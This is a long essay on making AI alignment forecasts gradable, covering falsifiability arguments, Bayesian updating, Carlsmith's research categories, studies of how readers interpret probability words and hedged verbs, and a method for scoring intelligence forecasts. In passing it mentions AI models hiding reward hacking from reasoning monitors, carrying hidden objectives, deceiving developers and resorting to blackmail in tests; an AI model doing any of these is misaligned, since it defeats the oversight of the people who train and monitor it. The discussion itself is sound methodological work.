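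Their own account of past progress is harder to check. They say that language models became dramatically more controllable between GPT-1 and GPT-5 because OpenAI released them, observed problems and patched them, not because it discovered a key solution to alignment. This amounts to calling repeated release "crucial". Nobody can rerun those years with RLHF and no public releases, or with the releases and no RLHF, to see which mattered more. Neither the forecast that this process will be enough for superhuman systems nor the forecast that it won't can be tested until those systems exist.

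### Falsifiable against whom?

Similar arguments appeared in the comments on *OpenAI could help X-risk by wagering itself*, a forum post from around 2023. The post asked whether an AI company could publicly stake its reputation on a claim about controlling its AI that outsiders could test and that would be strong evidence about whether extreme precautions are necessary. The commenter 1a3orn replied that the pessimists could make surprising predictions of their own without waiting for a company. 1a3orn understood MIRI to put the chance of catastrophe above 99%, and argued that a causal model good enough to support that number should also give precise predictions about the years before, just as an astronomer who foresees an asteroid impact can say where in the sky to look for it.

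Another commenter answered that a prediction is falsifiable only relative to a rival view. For example, someone might predict that a fire in a room will grow and kill the dog inside. If the fire grows, that counts against people who thought it would go out, but people who expected it to grow and the dog to survive can't be tested against the prediction until the end. The commenter said that AI pessimists had predicted about a decade earlier that AGI would come within their lifetimes and would be a unified agent instead of a collection of tools. Many people disagreed then, but these predictions can't separate the pessimists from optimists who also expected a unified, agentic AGI.

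On this view, if a pessimist and an optimist make the same predictions up to 2030, no result before then can favour one over the other, so the optimist's forecast is as untested as the pessimist's. The commenter thought people should instead compare the two sides' arguments, assumptions and simplicity, as scientists do when two theories fit the same data.

The symmetry is real, but it supports the pessimists less than it seems to. A third commenter pointed out that the futurists Hans Moravec and Ray Kurzweil had made much the same predictions about AGI in the 1990s, so the successful predictions follow from a view that many optimists share. They don't support the disputed claim that AGI will cause a catastrophe. If no evidence favors one side over the other, a 99% probability of catastrophe has to rest entirely on argument.

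Some of the disagreement is about what "falsifiable" means. In the usual sense, a claim is falsifiable if a test could logically contradict it. "Nobody will ever build a safe superhuman system" is falsifiable in this sense because somebody could build one next year, but "somebody eventually will" is not, because it can't be contradicted at any finite date. In the relative sense, two views are falsifiable against each other if people expect to see evidence that should shift their confidence from one to the other. Uneventful years are then weak evidence against pessimism. One pessimist accepted in a forum debate that if people were still alive in 20 or 30 years, this would be evidence against his view. If he had given a 50% chance of catastrophe within 25 years and an optimist had given 5%, survival would favour the optimist by 0.95 to 0.5, or 1.9 to 1.

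Being hard to check doesn't make a claim false. "RLHF will not be enough" and "RLHF will be enough" are equally hard to check, and they can't both be false. But readers should be suspicious of high confidence in a claim that nobody can check.

### Good results before a late failure

Pessimists can also say that their theory covers the present, because they expect AI to look good until it fails badly. Some add that an endpoint can be easier to predict than the route to it. For example, nobody can say when a radioactive atom with a half-life of one minute will decay, but the chance that it lasts an hour is 1 in 2⁶⁰.

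Critics reply that people who can predict an endpoint can usually predict some of the events leading up to it. A scientist who forecasts the climate of 2100, for example, also has forecasts for 2040 and 2070. The atom example supports the critics more than the pessimists, because physicists know an atom's half-life from watching enormous numbers of similar atoms decay, and nobody has made comparable observations of superhuman AI systems.

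Critics mainly argue in response that a theory which allows any result before the failure should lose credibility relative to one that predicts those results precisely. Whether it does depends on the probabilities the pessimist gave in advance. Suppose researchers test an alignment method on a current model, and three views of the method are equally likely before the test.

| View of the method | Before the test | Chance of success in the test | After a success | After a failure |
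|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scales to superhuman systems | 33% | 0.9 | 45% | 10% |
| Works now, fails later | 33% | 0.9 | 45% | 10% |
| Fails already | 33% | 0.2 | 10% | 80% |

The probability of each hypothesis after a success is its starting probability times the chance of success under it, divided by the sum of those products for all three hypotheses. For "scales" this is (⅓ × 0.9) / (⅓ × 0.9 + ⅓ × 0.9 + ⅓ × 0.2) = 0.45. The success favours both "scales" and "works now, fails later" over "fails already" by 0.9 to 0.2, or 4.5 to 1. The ratio between "scales" and "works now, fails later" is 1, so the success is not evidence for one over the other.

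It still lowers the probability that the method won't be enough, from 67% to 55%, because that claim covers both kinds of failure. How far a particular pessimist should move depends on which failure they expected. Suppose two people both put 90% on the method not being enough. The first puts 85% on "works now, fails later" and 5% on "fails already", and should stay at about 90% after a success. The second puts 10% on "works now, fails later" and 80% on "fails already", and should drop to about 74%. If they had published only the 90%, readers could not have told which of them should change their mind.

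Suppose a pessimist declines to predict the test result, which amounts to giving success a probability of 0.5. Each success then favours "scales" over this noncommittal view by 0.9 to 0.5, or 1.8 to 1. If nine out of ten independent tests succeed, the ratio reaches about 40 to 1. In practice it would be much lower, because repeated tests of one model are not independent. The counter-argument works against this pessimist but not against one who wrote down 0.9 beforehand. A pessimist who says only afterwards that the theory implied 0.9 is claiming credit for a prediction without having risked being wrong.

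Another possible defence is that the theory applies only to superhuman systems, so the behaviour of today's models can't be evidence against it. That is consistent, but it also means that a model that resorts to blackmail in a test can't be evidence for the theory.

Probability theory requires anyone who would lose confidence in a method after a failed test to gain some after a successful one. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith has written about such limits on how people may expect their beliefs to change. For example, nobody should think it more than 50% likely that their confidence in something will later double. In the table, the test has a two-thirds chance of success, and the weighted average of the two possible later probabilities of "scales" (⅔ × 45% + ⅓ × 10%) is 33%, the same as the starting probability. Likewise, pessimists who say that recent misbehaviour has made them more worried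 are implying that better behaviour would have made them less worried, so in that sense their theory was testable.

### Which agendas can supply tests along the way

To tell a method that scales from one that works now but will fail later, researchers need a test that the second kind is less likely to pass. Such tests are much easier to find for some research agendas than for others. Carlsmith's *Can we safely automate alignment research?* divides research into three kinds by how people judge the results. His subject is whether AI systems could do the research, but forecasters can use the same division to see where intermediate tests are available.

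Carlsmith calls the easiest kind "number-go-up", because a clear metric either improves or doesn't. Researchers can measure how often a model flatters its users, or how often it exploits loopholes in a task instead of doing it, which is called reward hacking. A forecast about such a rate needs only a threshold and a date. But the number can improve while the problem remains. In one study he lists, Baker and colleagues (2025) trained a model not to show bad intentions in its written reasoning, which hid the reward hacking without removing it. A forecast that visible bad intentions would become rarer would have come true even though the reward hacking continued.

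In "normal science", people judge a result by whether the experiment was sound and what the result predicts next. Carlsmith thinks a lot of alignment research is like this, and that researchers are unusually well placed to do it because they can experiment freely on a model's behaviour and internals. He cites Marks and colleagues (2025), who examined whether auditing techniques could find hidden objectives in language models, and Burns and colleagues (2023), who tested whether weak supervision can bring out the abilities of a stronger model.

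The experiment on weak supervision comes closest to what forecasters need, since a weak supervisor of a strong model can stand in for people supervising a superhuman one. Suppose, for illustration, that a method has a 0.8 chance of passing such a test if it scales and a 0.4 chance if it will fail later. One success would favour "scales" by 2 to 1, and five independent successes by 32 to 1. The two camps would have to agree on real numbers before the test. A pessimist might fairly object that the strong model wasn't trying to deceive anyone, and experimenters could address this by including a deceptive model in the next test.

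Carlsmith suggests a similar test for scalable oversight. Developers would keep recent results in string theory out of a model's training data. Physicists who don't know string theory well would then use the model to try to reproduce those results. The experimenters would know the right answers, but the participants couldn't easily judge them, which is roughly the position people would be in with a superhuman system. He admits that such tests are harder to run in fields like philosophy, where experts don't agree on the answers.

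Carlsmith uses "conceptual research" to mean work that people can judge only by thinking and arguing about it, such as attempts to define agency formally, descriptions of how AI might become dangerous, and overall safety strategies. Even very abstract work doesn't count if it can be checked another way. Einstein's theory of relativity, for example, was a huge conceptual breakthrough, but physicists could test its predictions. He thinks humanity has a fairly weak record of judging conceptual research, with disagreements that persist for a very long time.

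A forecast that a theory of agency will be crucial therefore has few intermediate tests apart from other researchers' opinions. Carlsmith similarly expects conceptual work to be important on the way to safe superintelligence, although he finds some common arguments for this inconclusive. He gives no date, and his claim, too, depends on what would have happened otherwise, which nobody can observe.

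An agenda can contain more than one kind of research. Wentworth's plan starts with theory that is hard for outsiders to judge, but other people could test the resulting interpretability tools on real networks. They could grade forecasts about the tools well before anyone could grade the plan.

### Can early research state its criteria?

People who do conceptual work can reply that it is too early to ask them for a criterion, because nobody yet knows what a good result will look like and any criterion would be arbitrary. Leike gave a similar reason for OpenAI not defining a solution to superintelligence alignment more precisely.

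There is some historical support for this. According to Carlsmith, AI systems are now capable enough for researchers to test various ideas about scalable oversight and deceptive AI that used to be more theoretical. One early proposal for scalable oversight was debate (Irving and colleagues, 2018), in which two AI systems argue for different answers and a person judges between them. The language models of 2018 could not have held a useful debate about a difficult question, so a numerical pass mark would have been a guess about systems that did not exist.

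Early researchers can often state a comparison even when they can't state a number. Someone could have written "People who judge a debate between two AI systems will answer more accurately than people who hear from only one" in 2018, without knowing the model or the questions, and graded it years later. A researcher who can't state a comparison could still forecast when the idea will become testable, for example by giving a 40% chance that by 2030 someone will run an experiment whose result could count against the idea.

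The successful cases are also a selected group. Carlsmith says that conceptual work "sometimes" becomes testable, but he doesn't count the work that never did. His examples of conceptual research run from Nick Bostrom's 2014 book on superintelligence to Google DeepMind's 2025 account of its approach to AGI safety. Someone could take a complete list of such work and record how much of it led to an experiment within five years. Until then, funders who accept the early-stage defence can only guess whether an untested theory has a 60% or a 5% chance of becoming testable.

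The defence also doesn't justify confident wording. If researchers don't know what success would look like, they are poorly placed to say that their agenda "will be crucial". The same seems to apply to pessimists. One of their defenders argued on a forum that predictions of disaster rest on people's lack of understanding of how future AI will work, so it isn't strange that the predictions contain few details. That is reasonable, but it is hard to see how a lack of understanding could lead to a 99% probability of disaster.

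Ignorance can make failure almost certain when the target is small. People who don't understand rockets will miss the moon, and we can predict this without knowing how far they will miss by. Yudkowsky and Soares think the target is small because they consider it extremely unlikely that a mature AI's preferences would match human ones. Barnett and colleagues think training hits its target fairly reliably, because it adjusts every connection in the network directly, whereas evolution could shape human motives only through genes. Researchers can test part of this disagreement now by training models towards chosen motives and checking how those models behave in unfamiliar situations.

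## Experiments on how readers understand probability words and hedged verbs

In March 1951, American intelligence officials warned that an attack on Yugoslavia that year "should be considered a serious possibility". A few days later, the chairman of the State Department's Policy Planning Staff asked Sherman Kent, one of those officials, what odds they had in mind. Kent (1964) recalled in *Words of Estimative Probability* that he had meant about 65%, which jolted the chairman, whose staff had understood much lower odds. Kent then asked the colleagues who had approved the sentence with him, and their figures ranged from about 20% to about 80%.

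Kent and a colleague, Max Foster, drew up a table to prevent such misunderstandings. "Almost certain" would mean 93%, give or take 6 points, "probable" 75%, give or take 12, and "probably not" 30%, give or take 10. They reserved "possible" for important events whose odds nobody could estimate, and barred writers from putting "serious" or "distinct" in front of it. Some colleagues laughed at the table, and others objected that it gave language a bogus precision. Kent eventually gave up hope of an agreed vocabulary.

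Ten years after the Yugoslav estimate, the Joint Chiefs of Staff told President Kennedy that the CIA plan that became the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba had a "fair chance" of success. *Vague verbiage in forecasting* describes a workshop in which the company Good Judgment asks people to put a number on that phrase. Their answers ranged from 15% to 75%, with a median of 60%.

Wark's survey *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, published alongside Kent's essay, shows that people agree much less on the meaning of some expressions than of others. Wark asked intelligence analysts and policy officers to put percentages on 41 expressions, and 240 analysts and 63 officers answered. He counted a consensus on an expression only if at least 70% of the answers fell within 10 percentage points of the most common one.

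| Expression | Most common answer | Analysts within 10 points of it |
|---|---|---|
| Will | 100% | 91% |
| Probably | 75% | 90% |
| Likely | 70% | 83% |
| May | 50% | 73% |
| Might | 50% | 66% |
| Could | 50% | 60% |
| Possibly | 50% | 53% |
| Serious possibility | 60% | 49% |

The analysts agreed fairly well on what "likely" and "probably" meant, but not on "could" and "might", which are common in alignment forecasts. They took "will" to mean certain or nearly certain.

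When respondents marked a range, Wark recorded its midpoint, so someone who thought "possible" covered everything from 10% to 90% counted as 50%. The 50% figure for "could" and "might" may therefore combine people who took the words to mean an even chance with people who didn't think they implied any particular probability.

### How one reader understands "likely"

Even for a single reader, "likely" covers a range of probabilities, which group averages don't show. Wallsten, Budescu and colleagues (1986) measured this range in *Measuring the vague meanings of probability terms*. They showed participants a phrase such as "doubtful" and two spinners, each with a sector whose size represented the probability of an event. Participants judged which spinner the phrase described better and by how much.

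From many such comparisons, the researchers calculated a membership function for each person and phrase. The function gives every probability a grade between 0 and 1. A grade of 0 means that the phrase doesn't describe that probability at all, and 1 means that it describes it perfectly. An invented reader might have these grades for "likely", with 0 everywhere else:

| Probability | 50% | 60% | 70% | 80% | 90% |
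|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grade for "likely" | 0.2 | 0.7 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.3 |

The best single translation of "likely" for this reader is either the peak, 70%, or the average of the probabilities weighted by their grades. The weighted average is (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.7 × 1.0 + 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.3) / (0.2 + 0.7 + 1.0 + 0.8 + 0.3) = 2.13 / 3.0, or 71%. The grades measure how well "likely" describes each probability. The 0.3 under 90% means that "likely" describes a 90% chance rather poorly, not that there is a 30% chance the writer meant 90%.

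Wallsten and colleagues checked their functions with a second task, in which participants judged which of two phrases better fitted a spinner. The functions from the first task predicted these judgments well. Differences between people were large but stable, so carelessness alone could not explain them.

The same researchers asked for the lowest and highest probability each phrase could stand for. *A review of human linguistic probability processing* (Wallsten and Budescu, 1995) reports that the typical range was about 10 points wide for "almost certain" and more than 50 for "possible".

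The shape of the function also varies. In a later experiment by Budescu and Wallsten, 67% of the functions for "unlikely" had a single peak and 25% fell steadily as the probability rose. For readers whose function falls steadily, the best example of an unlikely event is one that almost can't happen. If a critic writes that RLHF is "unlikely" to work on superhuman systems, these readers may take it as a near-dismissal, while others think it means a one-in-five chance.

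Putting a probability word in a full sentence can increase disagreement about its meaning. According to Wallsten and Budescu's review, Ruth Beyth-Marom found in 1982 that political forecasters' numerical translations of most expressions varied more when the expressions appeared in a specific context than when they appeared alone. Wallsten and Budescu suggest that people interpret the context differently, and therefore the expression too.

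Readers adjust a probability phrase to how common they think the event is. The US National Weather Service allows its forecasters to use "chance" of rain only for probabilities of 30% to 50%. When weather forecasters were given the word in a medical setting, they read it as 39% on average for a twisted ankle being sprained rather than broken, which is common, but as 18% for a flu shot having life-threatening effects, which is rare. Their training had not fixed the word's meaning outside weather reports. By the same logic, if someone writes that there is "a chance" an alignment agenda will succeed, a reader who thinks most agendas fail should hear a lower number than one who thinks most succeed. Both might agree with the sentence, which would hide their disagreement about alignment.

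In two experiments in the review, people who received a verbal forecast generally gave it a value closer to 50% than the sender had intended. A person or program that codes "likely" as 70% every time is consistent, but the writer may have meant 85%.

### Printing the numbers beside the words

Many organisations try to solve the problem with an official scale. Teigen (2022), in *Dimensions of uncertainty communication*, compares several that are inconsistent with one another, including the scale used by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which reviews climate research for governments.

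| Scale | What "likely" means |
|---|---|
| Kent, who treats it as a synonym of "probable" | 63–87% |
| US National Weather Service, for rain | 60–70% |
| IPCC | 66–100% |
| NATO | 60–90% |
| US intelligence directive ICD 203 | 55–80% |

An event with a 95% chance is "likely" on the IPCC's scale but above the "likely" range on the other four. Few readers would guess that the IPCC's categories overlap, so that an event with a more than 90% chance is both "likely" and "very likely".

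David Budescu and his colleagues tested whether people read the IPCC's probability terms as the IPCC intends. They took eight sentences from its reports, each containing "very unlikely", "unlikely", "likely" or "very likely". One group could click a link to the IPCC's scale, which gives a probability range for each term, and another saw the range in brackets after the term. Participants' readings were consistent with the scale 27% of the time with the link and 40% with the brackets. People in the first group clicked the link only about one time in eight.

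A separate study by Budescu's team included a control group that never saw the scale. Participants' best estimates fell within the official range 21% of the time in that group, 19% among those who could consult the table, and 30% among those who saw the numbers in the text, so access to the table alone did not help. On average, participants took "likely" to mean 54%, although the IPCC's range begins at 66%. Their readings also varied with their ideology and their beliefs about climate change. People in rival alignment camps may similarly interpret each other's "likely" according to what they already believe.

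The IPCC's overlapping categories may have caused some of the confusion. Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019), in *Verbal probabilities*, ran a similar experiment with the categories in ICD 203, which don't overlap. In it, 924 members of the public, most of them Australian, read eight sentences from US intelligence reports and gave their lowest, best and highest estimates of the probability each writer had in mind.

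The researchers compared each participant's range with the official one by dividing the width the two ranges shared by the total width they covered. For example, if a participant reads "very unlikely" as 1–15% and the official range is 5–20%, the ranges share 10 points and together cover 19, so the overlap is 10/19, or 53%.

| What participants saw | Average overlap with the official range | Best estimates inside it |
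|---|---|---|
| Words only | 32% | 59% |
| Link to the table | 39% | 64% |
| Numbers on hovering over the word | 40% | 65% |
| Numbers in brackets | 66% | 82% |

Again, fewer than half of the people who could open the table did so. Printing the range in brackets in the same sentence worked much better, but 18% of best estimates still fell outside it.

Participants' interpretations varied more for negative words than for positive ones. The standard deviation of their best estimates was about 21 percentage points for "unlikely" and 13 for "likely". Wintle and colleagues suggest that people learn less from events that don't happen because they notice them less. If the difference holds for alignment forecasts, readers would interpret a forecaster who gives a method a 30% chance of scaling more consistently if the forecast said "likely to fail" rather than "unlikely to scale".

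### "Can", "could" and "will"

Official probability scales generally leave out hedged verbs, but writers still use them. Teigen points out that "can" and "could" appear repeatedly in IPCC reports, although the IPCC has never assigned them a probability range.

"Could" also has two meanings, which Kent separated in a footnote. It can mean "it is possible that", or it can describe a capability. "The Soviets could develop such a radar" may mean only that they have the means to do so. "Interpretability could catch a deceptive model" is ambiguous in the same way. A laboratory demonstration would prove the claim if the writer means a capability, even if no developer ever used the tool, but it would prove very little if the writer means that a developer may catch a model this way in practice.

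Even when "can" clearly refers to an outcome, speakers and listeners understand it differently. Teigen and Filkuková (2013), in *Can > Will*, asked people to write natural sentences with "will" or "can" about products that vary, such as laptop batteries that last between 1.5 and 3.5 hours. Participants typically used "will" for low or middling values (1.5 or 2.5 hours), often with "at least" or "about", and "can" for the maximum (3.5 hours), often with "up to".

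In a fifth experiment, Teigen and Filkuková found that people who read that an outcome "can" happen took it to be possible, but also thought it was probable. Speakers tend to choose "can" for extreme results, which are usually rare, but listeners expect those results to happen.

Juanchich, Teigen and Gourdon (2013), in *Top scores are possible, bottom scores are certain*, measured a similar gap for the word "possible". They asked 43 Norwegian students what probability a speaker had in mind when saying "It is possible that the laptop battery will last 3 hours", and the average answer was 53%. They also showed 50 online participants a bar chart of how long batteries had lasted and asked them to complete the sentence "It is possible that the battery will last … hours", then repeated the task with two other products. For each product, between 73% and 77% of participants chose the highest value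 on the chart. In earlier studies of this kind, only 5% to 10% of the batteries had lasted that long. Teigen, Juanchich and Filkukova, in *Verbal Probabilities*, also found that speakers associate "possible" with high or maximal values that are unlikely.

The pattern could mislead readers of alignment forecasts. Suppose a researcher expects an interpretability tool to find about 30% of the flaws that testers plant in a model, and sees a 5% chance that it finds 80%. The researcher could honestly describe the best case as "The tool could find 80% of planted flaws." But a reader who takes "could" to mean a 50% chance would infer a probability ten times higher than the researcher's. If the tool finds 30%, the researcher's private forecast gets a Brier score of 0.05² = 0.0025, and the reader's inferred forecast gets 0.5² = 0.25.

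"X could solve Y" doesn't show the range of possible outcomes. A method can help a little, help a lot or solve the problem, and "solve" is the top of that range. If researchers use "could" as the participants used "can", they will choose "could solve" when a full solution is the least likely of the three outcomes. This is an extrapolation, because battery life is measured in hours, whereas "solve" sounds all-or-nothing. The analogy works best for claims about quantities, such as how many flaws a tool finds or how much research an AI system takes over.

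Readers may also interpret the same verb differently for benefits and harms. In *Interpretations of "can" and "will" in Consumer Communication About Risks and Benefits*, Filkukova and Teigen asked people how often products such as cosmetics and drugs have the effects that a text says they "can" or "will" have. When the text said "can", participants judged harmful side effects to be more frequent than intended benefits. "AI systems could deceive their developers" may therefore sound more probable than "interpretability could catch them", even if the writer considers both equally likely.

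Numbers seem to prevent the habit of naming the extreme. When Juanchich and colleagues replaced the words with numerical probabilities in their last experiment, participants no longer favored the extreme value. The researcher with the interpretability tool could write "It will probably find about 30% of planted flaws, and there is a 5% chance that it finds 80% or more." Adding only "up to 80%" would make clear that 80% is a maximum, but not how likely it is.

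Writers also sometimes stack hedges, as in "we believe it likely". Kent noted that if "we believe" and "likely" each meant 75%, together they would mean 56%, or odds of about 1.3 to 1 instead of 3 to 1. He thought writers almost never intend this and add "we believe" only to sound modest, so he would have counted only "likely". That rule helps with some combinations, but not with the "probably predictably" quoted earlier.

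### Why writers prefer words

People tend to prefer giving probabilities in words and receiving them in numbers. In a 1990 study by Ido Erev and Brent Cohen, most of the sports journalists who forecast events in basketball games wanted to use words, while most of the students who had to bet on those forecasts wanted numbers. In a later survey of 442 students, described by Wallsten and Budescu, 65% preferred to give probabilities verbally, 70% preferred to receive them numerically, and 35% held both preferences. Almost nobody preferred to give numbers and receive words.

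Respondents who preferred words called them easier and more natural, while those who preferred numbers valued their precision. Both preferences are reasonable, because someone with a rough opinion doesn't want to suggest more knowledge than they have, and someone who has to act on another person's opinion wants to know roughly how likely that person thinks the event is.

The preference for words also depends on what people are unsure about. In the first two experiments of *Do people really prefer verbal probabilities?*, participants more often used words when the uncertainty came from their own lack of knowledge or from an individual case's tendencies, and numbers when it was based on a distribution. The difference shrank greatly in a third experiment, which held the precision of the information constant. Alignment researchers have no table of how often research agendas succeed, and people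 in that position tend to choose words.

People also choose weaker probability words out of politeness. Teigen cites research on doctors who tell a patient that a tumour is "possibly" malignant when they think it probably is. Patients often recognise the understatement, but those who take it literally will be misled. A researcher who writes that a colleague's plan "might not work" may also mean that it probably won't, and a coder cannot reliably detect this from the text.

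Vague wording can protect the writer, too. Kent accused his own profession of looking for expressions that seemed definite but freed the writer of responsibility. Vague words also make it easier for writers to fool themselves, so the evasion need not be deliberate. Piercey, who studied motivated reasoning in accounting, argues that words leave more room than numbers for judgements that suit the person making them. Someone who wants a research agenda to succeed can call a 55% chance "likely" and leave readers thinking it is 70%, but to write "70%" they would have to believe it or lie.

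Forecasters don always look more credible when they state probabilities in numbers rather than words. *Cultivating credibility with probability words and numbers* (Collins and Mandel, 2019) confirmed earlier findings that numbers make a forecaster more credible when an event given a low probability happens anyway. But when the unlikely event didn't happen, forecasters who had used words were more credible, and for high-probability forecasts the format made no difference. Collins and Mandel also found that words conveyed an implicit recommendation more clearly than they conveyed the probability, while numbers did the reverse. This makes words appealing to alignment researchers who want to win support for an agenda.

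Erev, Wallsten and Neal argued in 1991 that vague information can benefit a group because people will act on it in different ways, which makes it more likely that at least some of them succeed. Their experiment supported this. By the same argument, precise forecasts about alignment might lead everyone to choose the same agenda. But funders who know the probabilities can deliberately spread their money across agendas, which will probably work better than relying on misunderstandings to spread it.

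### What vague words cost

In experiments on decisions, probability words did less harm than one would expect. In one that Wallsten and Budescu describe, people bid for lotteries whose probabilities appeared as words, numbers or pictures. They won only 1.2% more and lost 4.7% less with numbers than with words. The basketball bettors did equally well with words and numbers. In one study, estimates based on words were worse when there were four possible outcomes instead of two, but the other experiments found no difference in average decision quality.

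Wallsten and Budescu's explanation is that people narrow a vague phrase to a single value when they have to act. They ignore probabilities whose grade is below some threshold, then choose from the rest, favoring those with higher grades. With a threshold of 0.6, the invented reader above would choose among 60%, 70% and 80%, most often picking 70%. Individual decisions vary more than they would with numbers, but the errors roughly cancel out on average. A funder who makes one large decision gets little benefit from that averaging.

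Verbal and numerical probabilities can also direct people's attention to different things even when the average responses to them are equal. In another set of experiments, participants ranked gambles in which the larger prizes were less likely. They ranked the gambles by prize size when the probabilities were verbal and by probability when they were numerical. Many alignment agendas are gambles of this kind, with an enormous prize and an uncertain chance of success. If funders behave like the participants, they will focus on the prize when they read "might solve alignment" and on the probability when they read "has a 3% chance of solving alignment."

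For forecasting accuracy, the cost of rounding a number to a phrase is easy to calculate. Suppose an event has a true probability p and the forecaster reports f. The expected Brier score is

p(1 − f)² + (1 − p)f² = p(1 − p) + (f − p)²

The forecaster can't change the first term. The second is the penalty for reporting f instead of p. In Kent's table, "probable" covers 63% to 87%, and a grader would enter the midpoint, 75%. The penalty is then 0.12² = 0.0144 for a forecaster who meant 63% and zero for one who meant 75%. If the intended probabilities are spread evenly over the range, the average penalty is 0.24²/12, or about 0.005.

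Friedman and colleagues rounded 888,328 numerical forecasts of geopolitical events to the precision of common probability phrases and found that accuracy consistently fell, so the forecasters' finer distinctions were more than guesswork. It isn't clear that alignment researchers can make equally fine distinctions. Participants in forecasting tournaments answer many questions that resolve soon, whereas someone predicting whether a research agenda will succeed may wait ten years for a single result.

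Counting only the loss from rounding also leaves out the larger loss that occurs when people translate a phrase differently. Kent meant 65% by "serious possibility", and a colleague meant 20%. If 65% was right, the loss from acting on 20% would be 0.45² = 0.2025, about 40 times the average loss from rounding within "probable". A writer who gives even a rough range, such as "60–80%", avoids most of that loss without claiming much precision.

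### When the event is vague as well

Nearly all of these experiments varied the likelihood word but used clear events, such as a spinner landing on a sector or a battery lasting three hours. Some of Wintle and colleagues' sentences described vague events, such as the overall situation in Afghanistan continuing to deteriorate, but participants only had to say what the authors meant by "very likely", not decide whether the situation had deteriorated.

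The remedy that worked best in these experiments therefore won't fix most of the alignment forecasts quoted earlier. "Interpretability will very likely (80–95%) be crucial" still leaves "crucial" undefined. Wallsten and Budescu argue that a probability can be only as precise as the event it describes. In their example, a forecaster can sensibly say there is "a good chance" that the noon temperature will exceed 75°F, but a 70% chance that noon will be "warm" makes little sense, because nobody knows which temperatures count as warm.

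Wark's survey provides some evidence that disagreement gets worse when a forecast also uses vague words for amounts and periods. About a third of respondents refused to put any number on a "significant" portion. Nearly everyone defined "the next few years", but 19% chose two to three years, 30% two to four and 34% two to five. A forecast that an agenda will make "significant" progress in "the next few years" would be hard to grade even if it gave an exact probability.

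Wark also included a sentence saying that North Korea had shown respect for US power and "we do not expect them to change this basic attitude". He then asked how likely this made continued provocations against South Korea, which the sentence didn't mention. For the word "expect" alone, 64% of analysts had been within 10 points of the most common answer, but for this question only 22% were, and the answers ranged from about 5% to 95%. Wark called the question a non sequitur, but coders face a similar task when they ask what "interpretability will be crucial" implies about a particular safety report.

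## Turning the wording of intelligence reports into probabilities

Researchers have graded thousands of intelligence forecasts, which have many of the same faults as the alignment claims quoted earlier. Some researchers asked several readers what probability each text implied, while others used a fixed table that gives each phrase one number.

The best-known study of expert forecasting, Tetlock's *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), drew on more than ten thousand predictions about 57 countries over 14 years. Lehner and colleagues point out that Tetlock wrote carefully defined questions and asked the experts for numbers, and did not examine the forecasts they had published. His results show how well experts answer clear questions that someone else has chosen. Experts choose both the questions and the wording in their own articles, and those forecasts could be more or less accurate.

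Lehner's team, most of whom worked at the non-profit MITRE Corporation, wanted to grade the published forecasts, but many analysts disliked the idea. Lehner, Michelson and Adelman (2010) paraphrase their objections in *Measuring the Forecast Accuracy of Intelligence Products*. Some analysts said grading was impossible, because nobody had made a definite forecast or because policy makers might have read the forecast and prevented the event. Others said early warnings are useful precisely because they come before anyone is confident. The researchers replied that an analyst can word a warning as a small chance, and that such warnings are well calibrated if most of the events don't happen. They proposed to measure the effect of prevention by having independent judges sort forecasts by whether they had influenced events.

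They also doubted that analysts could track their accuracy from memory. Tetlock's experts had given numerical probabilities, yet they later remembered them as 10 to 15 percentage points closer to what had happened. Someone who wrote only that an event "may occur" can honestly remember having meant "probably" if it happened and "probably not" if it didn't.

### From a sentence to a score

A sentence about Iraq illustrates the four-step method that Lehner's team developed. In a National Intelligence Estimate of January 2007, a joint assessment by US intelligence agencies, analysts wrote that Iraq's neighbours were "not likely to be a major driver of violence or the prospects for stability".

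First, a coder extracts the forecast events by a written rule. This sentence contains two. The first is that the involvement of outside actors will not be a major driver of violence in Iraq between January 2007 and July 2009. The coder drops "likely", because readers will judge the probability later, but keeps "major driver", however vague it is. Lehner and colleagues wanted to grade whole documents, and choosing only the clear forecasts or tidying up the others would have misrepresented those documents. The coder also leaves out the analysts' explanation, that Iraq's sectarian conflict sustained itself, so a document could get a good score for conclusions reached by bad reasoning.

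When a forecast had no deadline, the researchers chose one and asked readers for the probability that the event would happen by then. Their choice can change the answer a great deal. An event with a 20% chance of happening in any one year has a 1 − 0.8^2.5 = 43% chance of happening within two and a half years. Readers can allow for this, but they are then assigning a probability to a forecast that the author never quite made.

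The rule excludes conditional forecasts, which nobody can score if the condition fails. This keeps the procedure simple but leaves out forecasts by analysts who were careful enough to state their assumptions.

In the second step, several readers receive the document and the list of events. Each writes down the probability that the document implies for each event, regardless of their own beliefs, and the researchers average the answers. For the violence item, one reader inferred 80%, another inferred 85%, and a third gave no answer, so the average was about 83%. Readers could skip an item, for example if they saw more than one meaning in it.

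In the 2010 paper, five readers' figures for the same item all fall between 70% and 85%. Lehner and colleagues treat such agreement as a sign that the average fairly represents what the document conveys, and wide disagreement as evidence that the forecast was largely meaningless. But the five readers only had to agree on how strong "not likely" sounded, and each could have had a different idea of what counts as a major driver.

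In the third step, at least two outcome raters independently research whether each event happened, without seeing the document or the inferred probabilities. They read a description of the event in the past tense and choose one of five answers, from "true" through "I don't know" to "false". The researchers counted "I tend to think that it occurred" as "true", and included the milder answers only to encourage raters to commit to an answer.

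Blind rating prevents someone who admires an author, or knows that the author was confident, from stretching a vague phrase to fit. But analysts mostly write about what they expect to happen, so a rater who knows this can still guess that the analyst probably expected a statement to come true. The word "not" in a statement may also reveal whether the analyst expected it to come true.

One rater judged the violence statement false, meaning that outside actors had been a major driver, and the other couldn't answer. The 2010 paper quotes a complaint about this kind of item: "What the heck does 'major driver' really mean?" The researchers accepted a single definite answer if no other rater contradicted it, so the statement counted as false.

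In the last step, the researchers calculated the absolute error, which is the distance between the inferred probability and the outcome. Here it is 0.83 − 0 = 0.83. If the one rater with an opinion had answered "true", the error would have been 0.17.

| Event in Iraq, 2007 to mid-2009 | Average inferred probability | Outcome ratings | Absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arab groups in Kirkuk violently resist Kurdish encroachment | 0.88 | True, don't know | 0.12 |
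| Outside actors are not a major driver of violence | 0.83 | False, don't know | 0.83 |
| Outside actors are not a major driver of stability | 0.83 | True, don't know | 0.17 |
| Syria provides a safe haven for Iraqi Baathists | 0.85 | True, true | 0.15 |
| Syria does too little to stop foreign jihadists | 0.85 | True, true | 0.15 |
| Turkey eliminates a Kurdish group's safe haven in northern Iraq | 0.50 | True, false | None |

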